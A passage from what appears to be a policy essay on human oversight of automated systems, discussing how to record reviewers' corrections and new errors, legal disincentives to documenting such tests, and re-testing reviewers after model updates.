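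An honest record of Reviewer A's work would include both the 200 corrections and the 190 new mistakes. A company's lawyers may well advise against writing this down because a claimant could use it in court, whereas a policy document or training certificate doesn't carry that risk. Organisations that test their reviewers would then be easier to sue than those that don't. Regulators could reduce this problem by being more lenient with organisations that have measured a weakness and are fixing it than with those that failed to measure.

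The file also goes out of date. The EDPS checklist calls for reassessing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make reviewers' training obsolete. An update can also replace familiar errors with new ones, so a catch rate from last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. An office should record the model version with every result and repeat at least the planted cases after a major update.
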